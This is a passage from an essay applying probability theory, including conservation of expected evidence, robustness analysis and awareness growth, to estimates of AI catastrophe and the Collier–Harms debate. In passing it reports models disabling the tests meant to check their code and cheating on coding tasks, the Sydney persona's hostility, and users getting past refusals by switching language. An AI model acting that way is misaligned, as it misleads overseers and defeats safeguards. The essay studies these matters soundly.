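Soares also suggested writing out the conditions for *survival* as a chain. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might put these at 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. This is the pessimists' objection in reverse, and it is just as good. A person who accepted both this chain and the 51% chain for catastrophe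 would have about 26% left over for futures that neither describes. How they divide that remainder between survival and catastrophe matters a great deal, and multiplying stages does not help them decide.

### Collier and Harms on grown and crafted AI

In September 2025 Collier and Harms argued over whether Yudkowsky and Soares can claim that their argument is independent of architecture. Collier expected them to say that the essential dynamics of superintelligence don't depend on any particular architecture, and asked why their book then spends so much time on one. In the second chapter, they use the fact that AIs are "grown, not crafted" as evidence that AIs will have strange values nobody chose. But Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people *would* craft AIs.

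As Collier remembers it, the older argument was that an AI's values would shift suddenly and drastically as it rapidly improved itself into a superintelligence. She wrote that if this is right, the techniques people used on its weaker ancestors are irrelevant. She also thought that growing an AI might count against the argument for catastrophe, because the most capable systems learn from human text and have had recognisable motives when they misbehaved. Her example was "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Developers have since made such overt hostility very rare. She objected that the authors used facts about current AI when these helped their case and otherwise relied on pure reason.

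Harms accepted the independence claim ("Yes! Exactly!") but gave four reasons for still discussing current systems. Discussing them shows that the authors understand modern AI, keeps the discussion to systems that readers know, makes clear how little researchers understand of what happens inside an AI, and shows which tools developers have for aligning one. He disputed that researchers have solved alignment even for today's models, which still sometimes disable the tests meant to check their code.

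Harms's first two reasons concern how to explain the argument to readers and are compatible with independence. But he also says that alignment is hard for the kinds of AI people build today, and that a "massive" reason is that people don't understand these systems. If he is right, this makes the alignment premise more probable for trained networks, but not for a system whose designers wrote and understood every part. For the premise to be as probable for designed agents, aligning them would have to involve some other difficulty of about the same size.

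Harms does supply one. He doesn't remember Yudkowsky ever resting the case on values shifting during self-improvement. He recalls the argument being that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or how to write a process that would find them. Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 chapter, with its genie that enforces moral principles literally, fits his version better than Collier's. But his version makes the argument depend more on the architecture. Values could shift during self-improvement in an AI of any origin, whereas the difficulty of writing values down is specific to systems whose programmers have to write them.

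On Harms's account, there are two arguments for the same premise, one for each architecture. They are consistent with each other, but an argument about one architecture may not apply to the other, so the case for trained networks has to rest on evidence about trained networks. Whether someone could have counted both grown and crafted AI as bad news depends on what probability theory permits, which the next step covers.

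Collier later withdrew her claim that the book's case needs an intelligence explosion in its most extreme form, though she still thought it needed a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. Her main complaint was that the authors had shown why current techniques *might* fail and concluded that they *will*. She would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of extinction, but she thought this book's title was much harder to support because it required showing that nothing anyone plans to do can work.

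Another commenter defended the book's argument by pointing out that AIs have got around their developers' safeguards many times, and asked why the safeguards would hold this time. In 2022, for instance, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and two years later users were still getting past the refusals by asking in Portuguese. Collier thought this was a fair reason to be very careful, but noted that plenty of other safeguards had worked. This track record also comes only from trained networks, and it supports a high probability of failure rather than near-certainty.

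Harms doesn't claim near-certainty in his defence either. He thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if progress is slow, but he describes himself and some others at MIRI as more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and says Yudkowsky's level of confidence is open to dispute. So he and Collier disagree less about whether catastrophe "might" or "will" happen than the tone of their exchange suggests.

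### When agreement between models is evidence

A pessimist could still count the agreement as evidence for catastrophe, because a conclusion reached from two such different pictures of AI may not depend on the details of either. Philosophers of science call this reasoning robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins proposed it in 1966 for fields such as ecology, where every model contains simplifications that the modellers know to be false. If several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. As Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt later applied the method more generally, to separate what is real from the artefacts of one way of looking at it.

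Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through an example about predators and prey. In the simplest model, the average number of predators divided by the average number of prey comes to

*rb / m*

where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, and *b* is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the ratio falls and the prey gain on their predators. If ecologists add a limit *K* to the number of prey the environment can support, the ratio becomes

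*(rb / m) × (1 − m / abK)*

where *a* is the rate at which predators capture prey. The populations no longer oscillate for ever as they did in the simple model, so that prediction came from a simplification. But the pesticide still shifts the balance towards the prey, and it does so in more complicated models as well.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If at least one model in a set is known to be true, any result they all share must be true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, the shared result could be false. Levins replied that observation was always involved, because modellers use it to choose their models and later to test the models' predictions.

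Their objection applies to the two pictures of AI. For someone who is sure that superintelligence will be a trained network, the danger of designed agents is no further reason to expect catastrophe. Someone who is unsure which architecture to expect can use the fact that both seem equally dangerous, because the overall risk is then the same however likely each architecture is. But the risk estimate for each architecture still needs its own justification.

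Weisberg answered Orzack and Sober by changing what robustness analysis is supposed to establish. Modellers look for a result that the models share, then for the structure that produces it in each. They interpret the mathematics as a claim about the world, and finally check what would break the connection between the structure and the result. This gives them a conditional claim that, other things being equal, if the structure is present, the result will follow. To apply it to a real case, they still have to show that the structure is present and that nothing interferes.

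Applied to AI, the conditional might be that if a system can overpower humanity and single-mindedly pursues long-term goals that conflict with human survival, catastrophe will follow. That is plausible for any architecture. But the conditional doesn't establish that a trained network will have such goals, and designed agents and trained networks may differ in this respect. Weisberg thinks ecologists trust their conditional because they have successfully described populations with this kind of mathematics before, but nobody has a record of successful predictions about superintelligences.

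Models can also agree because they all share an assumption. In *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, Lehtinen imagines a modeller who replaces one false assumption with another and still gets the same result. This shows that neither assumption was necessary. But if both versions contained another false component, that component could be responsible for the result, and the replacement would not reveal it.

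Harms explains that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the AI takeover story in their book without much self-improvement, to show that their core argument doesn't need any. Collier objected that the AI in the story still gains dangerous new abilities overnight, through a different breakthrough. If she is right, the story shows that the argument can do without self-improvement, but not that it can do without a sudden jump in abilities. Defenders of the book answered that recent advances in AI have been about as abrupt. That would make the jump a reasonable assumption, but the argument would still rely on it with or without self-improvement.

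Lehtinen argues in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, a forthcoming paper, that showing a result holds without a particular assumption should raise a modeller's confidence only if they had seriously thought that assumption might be responsible for the result. A good argument for AI catastrophe that doesn't assume hand-written utility functions should therefore raise the confidence of someone who believed the danger came from them, but barely affect someone who always thought them inessential. McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that a derivation is a logical truth, so learning it can't change an ideal reasoner's probabilities. Lehtinen replies that real modellers aren't ideal reasoners and don't know in advance what their assumptions imply.

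On this account, robustness makes a conclusion *more* credible, but not necessarily very credible. Lehtinen requires every assumption in the whole set of models to be either true or demonstrably unnecessary before we can be highly confident in the conclusion. Finding that two architectures both lead to catastrophe falls far short of that standard. The assumption that most needs testing is that the AI will single-mindedly pursue long-term goals. Carlsmith suspected that he had slipped into treating an AI as a rational maximiser at various points in his report. The argument from instrumental convergence can't drop this assumption, because an AI without long-term goals has no general reason to seek power. Defenders of the argument therefore need evidence that trained networks will have such goals.

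## Checking the revision against conservation of expected evidence

Harms says Yudkowsky believes that designed agents and trained networks are dangerous for different reasons. A critic may suspect that this argument is rigged so that any architecture engineers chose would count as bad news. The suspicion is sometimes justified, and we can tell when by using conservation of expected evidence, a short theorem of probability theory.

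### The theorem and its proof

*Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) introduces the theorem with an example from the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described in 1631 how their accusers reasoned. A woman who had led a wicked life was guilty, and so was one who had led a good life, because witches try to look virtuous. They took both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt. Someone who followed a single case would hear only one argument from each pair, but Spee met enough of the accused to hear both.

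Yudkowsky's point is that the accusers were breaking a law of probability as well as being unfair. Before looking at a piece of evidence, a person's credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold afterwards, weighted by how probable each result is. For catastrophe C and evidence E, the proof takes two lines:

*P(C) = P(C and E) + P(C and not E)*

*P(C) = P(C | E) × P(E) + P(C | not E) × P(not E)*

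The first line is true because E either happens or doesn't, and the second follows from the definition of conditional probability. An accuser who is 60% sure that a woman is guilty, but would be 70% sure after hearing either that her life was good or that it was wicked, should have been 70% sure from the start.

Here the evidence is the news that superintelligence will be a trained network, and all the estimates assume that somebody builds one. The theorem is then the weighted average from the first step, applied to how an estimate may change over time. Suppose someone is at 90%, and sees a 40% chance that AI will be trained and a 60% chance that it will be designed. If learning that it will be trained would raise their estimate to 95%, their estimate for designed AI has to satisfy

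*0.90 = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × x*

so *x* is about 0.87. The possible fall is smaller than the possible rise because it is more probable. Even if they thought training made catastrophe certain, their estimate for designed AI would only have to be 83%. So a person can find one architecture clearly worse and still be very worried about the other.

### Three ways to respond to the news

The table shows three people who all start at 90% and all give trained networks a probability of 40%.

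| Estimate if trained | Estimate if designed | Weighted average | Consistent with 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 95% | about 87% | 90% | Yes |
| 95% | 92% | about 93% | No |

The news would not change the first person's estimate. One result would make the second person more worried and the other less worried, as must happen if either result is to change the estimate at all. The third person, like Spee's accusers, would become more worried whatever happened, which violates the theorem.

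"Catastrophe is likely either way" describes the first person, whose estimate is high under both architectures. The theorem concerns how far an estimate moves from its starting value, so two high estimates are consistent with it if the starting estimate was just as high.

The first person can't treat the news as a further reason for alarm, but may still mention it when explaining the danger. Similarly, a doctor may know that a patient has one of two infections and expect death in either case. Once tests identify the infection, the doctor will describe it to explain why the patient is likely to die, even though the result didn't make death any more likely. Harms's account of the two arguments likewise gives one explanation for each architecture.

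To show that someone is in the third position, a critic therefore has to establish what the person's estimate was beforehand and that both results would have raised it. Gloomy remarks about both designed and trained AI are not enough. The comparison also has to hold everything else fixed, because a person who became more worried between 2006 and 2025 learned many things besides the architecture, including how soon powerful AI might arrive.

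The two results must also cover all the possibilities. The invented forecaster in the first step would have become more worried on learning either that people would design AI by hand or that they would breed it by artificial evolution. This is legitimate because learning of a third possibility, a trained network, would have lowered the estimate a great deal.

Carlsmith gives a much clearer example of the third position in a 2023 essay. In 2018 he overheard someone worried about AI say they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. Under that policy, experiments can raise the estimate but never lower it. Carlsmith notes that the remark was offhand, but anyone who meant it should already hold the higher estimate they expect the experiments to give them.

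*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly charges that whenever evidence seems to challenge Yudkowsky and Soares's views, they reply that their theory was compatible with it all along. If so, that evidence doesn't support their theory, but their reply doesn't violate the theorem, because evidence can be compatible with a theory without supporting it. The essay also reports that they cite AI misbehaviour, such as cheating on coding tasks, as just what their theory predicts. This does claim support, so the absence of misbehaviour would have had to count against the theory.

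A pessimist who confidently expected today's models to misbehave as they have gains little extra confidence from seeing it, though good behaviour could have lowered their confidence a lot. Suppose someone is 90% confident that catastrophe is coming, and thinks the models had a 95% chance of misbehaving this way if it is and an 80% chance if it isn't. Seeing the misbehaviour raises their confidence to only about 91%, whereas good behaviour would have lowered it to about 69%.

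Someone in the third position can also resolve it honestly by revising their credence now. Yudkowsky once wrote that people should sometimes be able to tell which way they would revise a belief if they knew any specifics about a subject instead of none. *Understanding Eliezer's “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* (2022) explains why this doesn't contradict conservation of expected evidence. If nearly everything a person might learn would raise their credence, and nothing would lower it much, their credence is too low and they should raise it now. One reader gave the example of someone who plans a project as if it will go smoothly, while expecting that something will go wrong.

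The third person in the table can do the same by moving from 90% to about 93% before hearing any news. Learning that AI will be trained would then raise the estimate to 95%, and learning that it will be designed would lower it to 92%. Neither conditional estimate has changed, so the critic's objection applied only to the starting number. Someone who says that AI looked more dangerous the more closely they examined it may be reporting this kind of correction. Once they have made it, they can't expect the next detail to raise their estimate on average.

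### How people misuse the rule

People can also apply the theorem too strictly. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Demski, 2019) describes several errors of this kind, some of which Demski made himself.

One mistake is to think that a test which can never return "safe" can't be evidence of danger. Demski replies that a "yes" can be evidence as long as the test could also have returned no result. The theorem balances making an observation against not making it, and not making it is different from observing the opposite. He gives the example of a proof that the axioms of set theory contradict each other. Such a proof would be decisive, although the axioms can't prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent.

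A pessimist can consistently say that an experiment could reveal a dangerous goal in an AI but that no experiment could prove there isn't one. Suppose they are 90% sure that a system has such a goal, and a search would find it 30% of the time if it exists and never otherwise. If the search finds the goal, their confidence rises to 100%, but if it finds nothing, their confidence must fall to about 86%, and further searches that find nothing must lower it again. The man Carlsmith overheard went wrong by refusing to revise his confidence downward.

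A second error concerns arguments from people who have already chosen their conclusion. Demski used to think he should ignore such arguments and consider only why the person came to hold the belief. He now recommends estimating how convincing the case would look given that its author picked the evidence, then revising according to how much stronger or weaker the actual case is. A reader who expects a strong case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and finds a mediocre one should become less worried, even though every argument in the book points towards catastrophe. Otherwise, readers could make themselves more pessimistic just by choosing to read pessimistic books.

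Demski also warns against judging a person's reasoning only by the broad category it belongs to. People with dramatic theories often find that every new fact fits, which is a reason for suspicion, but a critic who stops there ignores whatever else is known about the particular theory. Demski is similarly wary of assuming that someone who can't give a reason must be wrong, since people can have good grounds they can't put into words. If a pessimist can't reconstruct what they would have thought about designed AI, that doesn't show they would have counted it as bad news too. But he acknowledges that other people don't have to take an unexplained estimate seriously.

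### Regular or chaotic training

In 2025 Zack M. Davis, a writer on LessWrong, suggested a concrete question on which the evidence could have gone either way. Someone in 2006 who had read a description of stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, could have imagined that training would be *regular* or *chaotic*. If it was regular, the resulting network would depend on its design and data according to principles that scientists could learn in advance. If it was chaotic, the network would vary wildly with the exact path that training took.

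Davis thinks that a lot of MIRI's writing assumes chaos, while much of the evidence since 2006 points to regularity. He cites two findings in particular:

- Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that researchers can often connect the results of separate training runs by a continuous path of networks that all have low error. If the runs had ended in isolated valleys, the networks in those valleys might have behaved very differently on new data.
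- Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on different data can end up with the same internal way of representing it, closely enough that one model can reuse another's representations without extra training.

Davis adds that if training were really unpredictable, it would be hard to see why some current methods work at all, such as using a language model instead of human raters to judge another model's answers.

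To decide what these findings should do to an estimate of catastrophe, one has to ask what the opposite findings would have done. Suppose each training run had produced an unrelated network. Anyone who argues that catastrophe is likely because nobody can predict what training will produce would surely have counted this in their favour, and so they have to count regularity against it. (People who know how the research turned out may not be good judges of what they would have said beforehand.)

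The more confidently someone expected chaotic training, the more a finding of regular training should lower their estimate. Suppose someone in 2006 was 90% confident of catastrophe and thought regular and chaotic training equally likely. If chaos would have raised their estimate to 96%, regularity has to lower it to 84%. If they had been 70% sure of chaos, regularity would have to lower it to 76%.

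Defenders of a high estimate can reasonably reply that regularity in today's models may not extend to superintelligence. The findings don't rule this out. Two networks that both make few errors on the data researchers have can still act differently in situations outside it, as the agent in the CoinRun game did once the coin had moved.

But the reply also limits how much chaos in today's models could have raised the estimate. Suppose the 96% and 84% depend on whether the training of a *superintelligence* will be chaotic or regular, and the person again thinks the two equally likely. If regularity in today's models raises the probability of the regular case only from 50% to 60%, the estimate falls only from 90% to about 89%. If today's models had been as likely to prove chaotic as regular, finding chaos would have raised the estimate only to about 91%. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* makes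 the general point that a person can weaken possible counterevidence only by weakening the possible support to the same degree. Someone who would have found chaos in today's models alarming therefore can't consistently treat regularity in them as irrelevant.

Another commenter objected that training could produce the same result every time and still produce the wrong one, because a network picks up all the regularities in its data, including some that its developers can't see. Davis himself had mentioned an example, the 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that altered images often fool image classifiers because the classifiers rely on features that help predict the right label but that people find counterintuitive.

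Davis disputes one argument for catastrophe, the one from unpredictability, but he doesn't conclude that humanity is safe. He expects the risk to grow as AI's abilities come less from human-written data and more from reinforcement learning, because developers may then reward the wrong thing, "eventually fatally". Someone who accepts his evidence should give the argument from unpredictability less weight, but how far their overall confidence in catastrophe falls depends on how much it rested on that argument.

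### Limits on later changes of mind

The theorem applies to any number of future revisions, not just the next one. Carlsmith uses it in his 2023 essay to limit how much more worried a sceptic can expect to become. A person should assign a probability of at most 1/*k* to their credence in something later reaching *k* times its current value. The limit is therefore 50% for a doubling and 10% for a tenfold rise.

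The reason is again that the average of a person's possible later credences must equal their current credence. If a person at 1% had a 60% chance of later being at 2%, those cases alone would contribute 1.2% to the average, which is already more than 1%. The limit covers *ever* reaching 2%, even if the credence later falls, because the same reasoning applies if we record the credence when it first reaches 2%, or at the end if it never does.

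The same rule limits how much hope a pessimist can expect to gain. Someone at 99% gives survival a probability of 1%. To fall to 50%, they would have to raise that probability fiftyfold, so they can give at most a 1 in 50 chance, or 2%, to ever doing so. For a fall from *p* to *q* the limit is

*(1 − p) / (1 − q)*

| Estimate now | Ever falling to 90% | Ever falling to 80% | Ever falling to 50% |
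|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | at most 10% | at most 5% | at most 2% |
| 95% | at most 50% | at most 25% | at most 10% |
| 90% | already there | at most 50% | at most 20% |

This restates the floor from the first step, but it covers every kind of news, which makes near-certainty easier to question in advance. Someone at 99% should be at least 98% sure that nothing they learn in the coming decades will ever bring them down to even odds, whether it is a new architecture, a successful theory of how networks form goals, or years of experience with far more capable systems. Many people who feel almost certain of catastrophe today would probably hesitate to say that.

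A person who has broken one of these limits shouldn't go back to the old number to look consistent, because a large revision that looks improbable by the old estimate may well show that the old estimate was careless. By his own rule, Carlsmith should have thought it less than 50% likely that he would more than double his 5% estimate, but he soon did. He considers whether he received enough worrying evidence in between, but he seems more inclined to think that 5% was too low. It implied a risk of only 8% once people could build the systems he was worried about, and he realised that he expected to be more frightened than that when faced with one. He advises saying "oops" and moving to the better estimate, and he gives the same advice to people who are nearly certain of doom.

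### Why an estimate can drift in one direction

People sometimes take the theorem to mean that a rational person can't predict which way their estimate will move. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky encouraged this reading. The post describes a slightly better reasoner as watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" while the reasoner's own beliefs follow a random walk.

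But the theorem fixes only the average, so a probable small rise can balance an improbable large fall. Demski gives the example of someone who already mostly believes a universal law. They can confidently expect to become a little more sure of it each time they check, because they will probably find no counterexample. The small chance of finding one, which would destroy the belief, balances the likely rise.

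Lewis uses the 2022 French presidential election as an example. A forecaster who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning should expect the next piece of news to favour him more often than not. If good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, the expected forecast is still 60% when good news has a probability of two thirds. So the forecaster should expect a run of small rises, but this doesn't justify raising the forecast to 70% now.

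Someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe will most likely become slightly more certain. A person at 99% might see about a 95% chance of rising to 99.5% and about a 5% chance of falling to 90%. So a pessimist whose estimate has crept up over years of AI news is not necessarily biased, and neither is an optimist whose estimate has crept down.

Some people should even expect their confidence to move *away* from the outcome they think most likely. Carlsmith reports an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down the river will say so. There is therefore an 80% chance that they will pass the first mile without seeing a sign and raise their estimated risk of death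 to 10%, even though they will probably live.

If we replace the waterfall with superintelligence, the overall estimate of catastrophe can drift up only from 8% to 10%, while the estimate given superintelligence stays at 10%. A passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% on seeing no sign has either learned something else or started with the wrong numbers.

Being ahead of the consensus is not good evidence of skill either. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is 90% and nine of the ten events happen, so the consensus is perfectly calibrated. An overconfident forecaster says 99% for all ten. On nine of the questions the consensus moves towards this forecaster, who seems to have seen the truth early, but the miss on the tenth makes the forecaster's overall accuracy score worse than that of the consensus. Someone who put catastrophe at 99% years ago, and has since watched other people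 become more worried, is in much the same position. Lewis recommends checking a forecaster's record over many questions, but nobody has such a record on superintelligence.

### How much an estimate should move in total

A rational estimate can drift, then, but it shouldn't swing back and forth too much. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a rational person has less than a half percent chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this idea into a statistical test that works even if the researcher doesn't know the correct probabilities.

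Movement here is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who revises by Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

For a single change from *p* to *p′*, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty works out as

*(2p − 1)(p − p′)*

By the theorem, the average of *p′* is *p*, so this expression averages zero. If someone's movement consistently exceeds their reduction in uncertainty, their credences tend to move back towards 50% more than they should.

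For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads is 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, credence in two heads rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the credence falls to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

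Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data. The first contained 593,218 probability estimates from 3,408 volunteers, who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The second came from the website Fangraphs, whose algorithm gives each baseball team's chance of winning after every play, and the third from the betting exchange Betfair.

| Source of the probabilities | Number of events | Movement divided by reduction in uncertainty |
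|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs algorithm | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair markets | 286,257 | 1.05 |

A rational forecaster would average 1. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much, and 64% of the volunteers showed excess movement. Those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second, which suggests a stable habit. The organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, so they may have been less careful than people with more at stake, but random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. On Betfair, most of the excess disappeared when the researchers left out very small trades.

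For a person at 99%, the initial uncertainty is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, which is the total squared movement they should expect between now and learning the answer. A single fall to 90% is a squared movement of 0.0081, more than four fifths of that total. Such a fall is permissible because the total is only an average, and most people at 99% should end up moving much less. But it should be rare, and it should hardly ever happen twice. The chance of falling from 99% to 90%, climbing back to 99% and falling to 90% again is at most about 0.9%, so someone who does this with every new model release was not really 99% confident.

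The test provides little evidence that someone is irrational if their estimate stays still. Augenblick and Rabin show that no single sequence of beliefs moves too little to be rational. For example, if a politician has a small chance of ruining their campaign each day but never does, their estimated chance of winning should rise in tiny steps whose squares add up to almost zero. The test also doesn't detect someone who ignores a piece of evidence altogether, because their beliefs look the same as if they had never received it. So a pessimist who has been at 99% since 2006 would pass, whether the change of architecture was irrelevant to their argument or they ignored the change.

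Testing a whole community of forecasters would be difficult for a different reason. The volunteers forecast nearly 300 events, so a run of surprising news about one event had little effect on the overall result. Estimates of AI catastrophe all concern the same event, and everybody revises them in response to the same news. If a thousand people sharply revise their estimates in the same direction on the same day, that is far less evidence of irrationality than if they had done so independently.

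In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If estimates of catastrophe follow the same pattern, people will revise them too much after each impressive demonstration or embarrassing failure, and those whose argument depended on hand-written goals will revise too little on learning that engineers no longer write the goals. These two errors could partly cancel out in the total movement of their estimates, so checking only the total could miss them.

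## When the new architecture was never on the list

If a person had never thought of an architecture, they had no estimate for it, so conservation of expected evidence can't be used to check how their confidence changed. Philosophers call it awareness growth when a person starts to consider a possibility they had missed. They disagree about how far the person's old credences should constrain the new ones.

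Neural networks are a borderline case. They date from the middle of the twentieth century, so most people who wrote about AI risk in the 2000s must have known of them. Anyone who thought them an unlikely route to superintelligence gave them a small weight, and the lower bound from the first step applies. But someone could know about neural networks without imagining a superintelligence that began as a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and for that person today's architecture was missing from the list.

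### Why Bayes' rule gives no answer

If the architectures on a list share the whole 100%, anything off the list implicitly has a probability of zero. Bayes' rule can't raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The statistician George Barnard complained about this in a discussion published in 1962, which *The "catch-all" factor* (2015) reprints. Probabilities add up to one only if somebody has listed every possible hypothesis, and he thought nobody ever could.

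Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, show how much can go wrong. A food inspector orders five dishes and tests each one for salmonella. She assumes a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which is about three million times as probable if the kitchen is careless as if it is careful. If she started with even odds, she is now more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless.

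Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated. Contaminated strips would certainly give five positives, whereas even a careless kitchen had only about a 0.03% chance of producing them. If she treats the three explanations as equally probable at the outset, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Her confidence in the careless kitchen falls from near certainty to about 0.03%, although she has run no new tests. Her old figure compared only two explanations. She might have suspected that another was missing, because even the better of the two made her results very surprising.

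### A reserve for unknown possibilities

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis to the list, meaning "none of the above". When somebody thinks of a new theory, its probability comes out of the catch-all's, and the probabilities of the old theories don't change. John Earman, who called this "shaving off", worried in 1992 that later theories would start with smaller and smaller probabilities. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 5%, the second 2.5% and the third 1.25%.

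Even a new architecture that starts at 5% will reach 50% if the evidence is nineteen times as probable when superintelligence will have that architecture as when it won't. But the size of the reserve is hard to justify, since nobody knows what is in it. Shimony therefore didn't give it a number, and Wenmackers and Romeijn do much the same. They accept that every other probability then becomes conditional on the truth being on the list. A forecaster who follows them and reports 95% for catastrophe means 95% if superintelligence has one of the architectures on the list.

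In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make sense of a catch-all whose contents they can't describe. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the usual objections to catch-alls are unfounded, and that awareness growth consists in learning to make finer distinctions among possibilities the catch-all already covered.

For AI the defence seems right, since "people will build it in some way I haven't thought of" is easy enough to understand. But the reserve helps less with estimating the chance of catastrophe. Someone who put catastrophe at 90% for "some other architecture" was averaging over everything the phrase might cover, so they could consistently hold a much lower or higher figure for trained networks once they had thought of them.

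### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule that doesn't need a reserve. A person who thinks of a new possibility should make room for it by shrinking the old credences in equal proportion. For any two old possibilities A and B,

*P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)*

where P⁺ is the credence after the list has grown. Bayes' rule strikes out possibilities and keeps the ratios among those that remain, and this rule does the same thing in reverse.

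Suppose a forecaster has thought of only two architectures. They give a weight of 0.6 to hand-designed AI and 0.4 to AI bred by artificial evolution, and they put the chance of catastrophe at 97% with the first and 95% with the second. Their overall estimate is 96.2%. They then think of trained networks and give them a weight of 0.5. Under the rule, the old weights shrink to 0.3 and 0.2, which preserves their ratio of 3 to 2.

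The rule does not determine the 0.5. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, note that it leaves the revised probabilities partly open, and they add an assumption to narrow them down. The rule also does not determine the probability of catastrophe with a trained network, which the forecaster has never had to consider. The two old architectures contribute 48.1 points to the new overall estimate, and the rest depends on that probability.

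| Estimate of catastrophe with a trained network | New overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 58% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 88% |
| 96% | 96% |

To stay at 95% overall, the forecaster needs an estimate of about 94% for trained networks.

The rule would give the missing number if it also applied to catastrophe and survival, which the forecaster had already considered and put at 96.2% and 3.8%. If the ratio between those two has to stay the same, the overall estimate stays at 96.2%, and the estimate for trained networks must also be 96.2%. The old confidence would then carry over to any new architecture, even one the forecaster had just heard of.

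### Why the ratios sometimes have to change

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two examples that show what is wrong with this. In one, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so the guest's probability that the singer is a tenant is 50%. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. The guest should still think Bob and the landlord equally likely, so the probability that the singer is a tenant should rise above 50%.

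In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The chance of tails should stay at 50%, and only the chance of seeing a lion should fall. The credences in the two examples had the same structure beforehand, but credence in the broad category should rise in one and stay the same in the other. No rule based only on the earlier credences can get both right.

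If the forecaster reached 96.2% by adding up what they expected from each architecture, the total may change when a new architecture is added, as in the tenant example. If they had a reason to expect catastrophe whatever people build, a new architecture doesn't change the figure, just as a new picture on the coin doesn't change the chance of tails. So the forecaster can keep the old figure only if the argument behind it passes the independence test in the second step.

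Steele and Stefánsson reach a similar conclusion by another route. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house when she had said she would be working late, and he becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning his surprise party. This makes an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship, even though he had already considered both. Steele and Stefánsson think the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities should stay fixed only when the new possibility has no bearing on which of them is true. For catastrophe and survival, a new architecture meets that condition only if it is exactly as dangerous as the old ones were on average, which the forecaster still has to work out.

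Even the ratio of 3 to 2 might have to change. The success of training could suggest that automated search beats human design in general, which would favour artificial evolution over design by hand. The forecaster might also decide that training is a kind of artificial evolution they had overlooked, in which case its weight should come only from artificial evolution's 0.4. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that Mahtani's cases call for two stages, in which a person first revises the list of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to it. On this account, a rule about ratios can't be applied until the person has settled how the new possibility relates to the old ones.

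Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, is more sceptical about rules. He examines what six arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating imply when a person's list grows. When the new possibility lies wholly outside the old list, none of them really limits the person's new credences. The old credences do have a defect once the list has grown. Our forecaster would have paid 60p for a bet worth £1 if people design superintelligence by hand, and 40p for a similar bet on artificial evolution. They could not profit from the two bets together. They would break even if either happened and lose the whole pound if superintelligence was a trained network.

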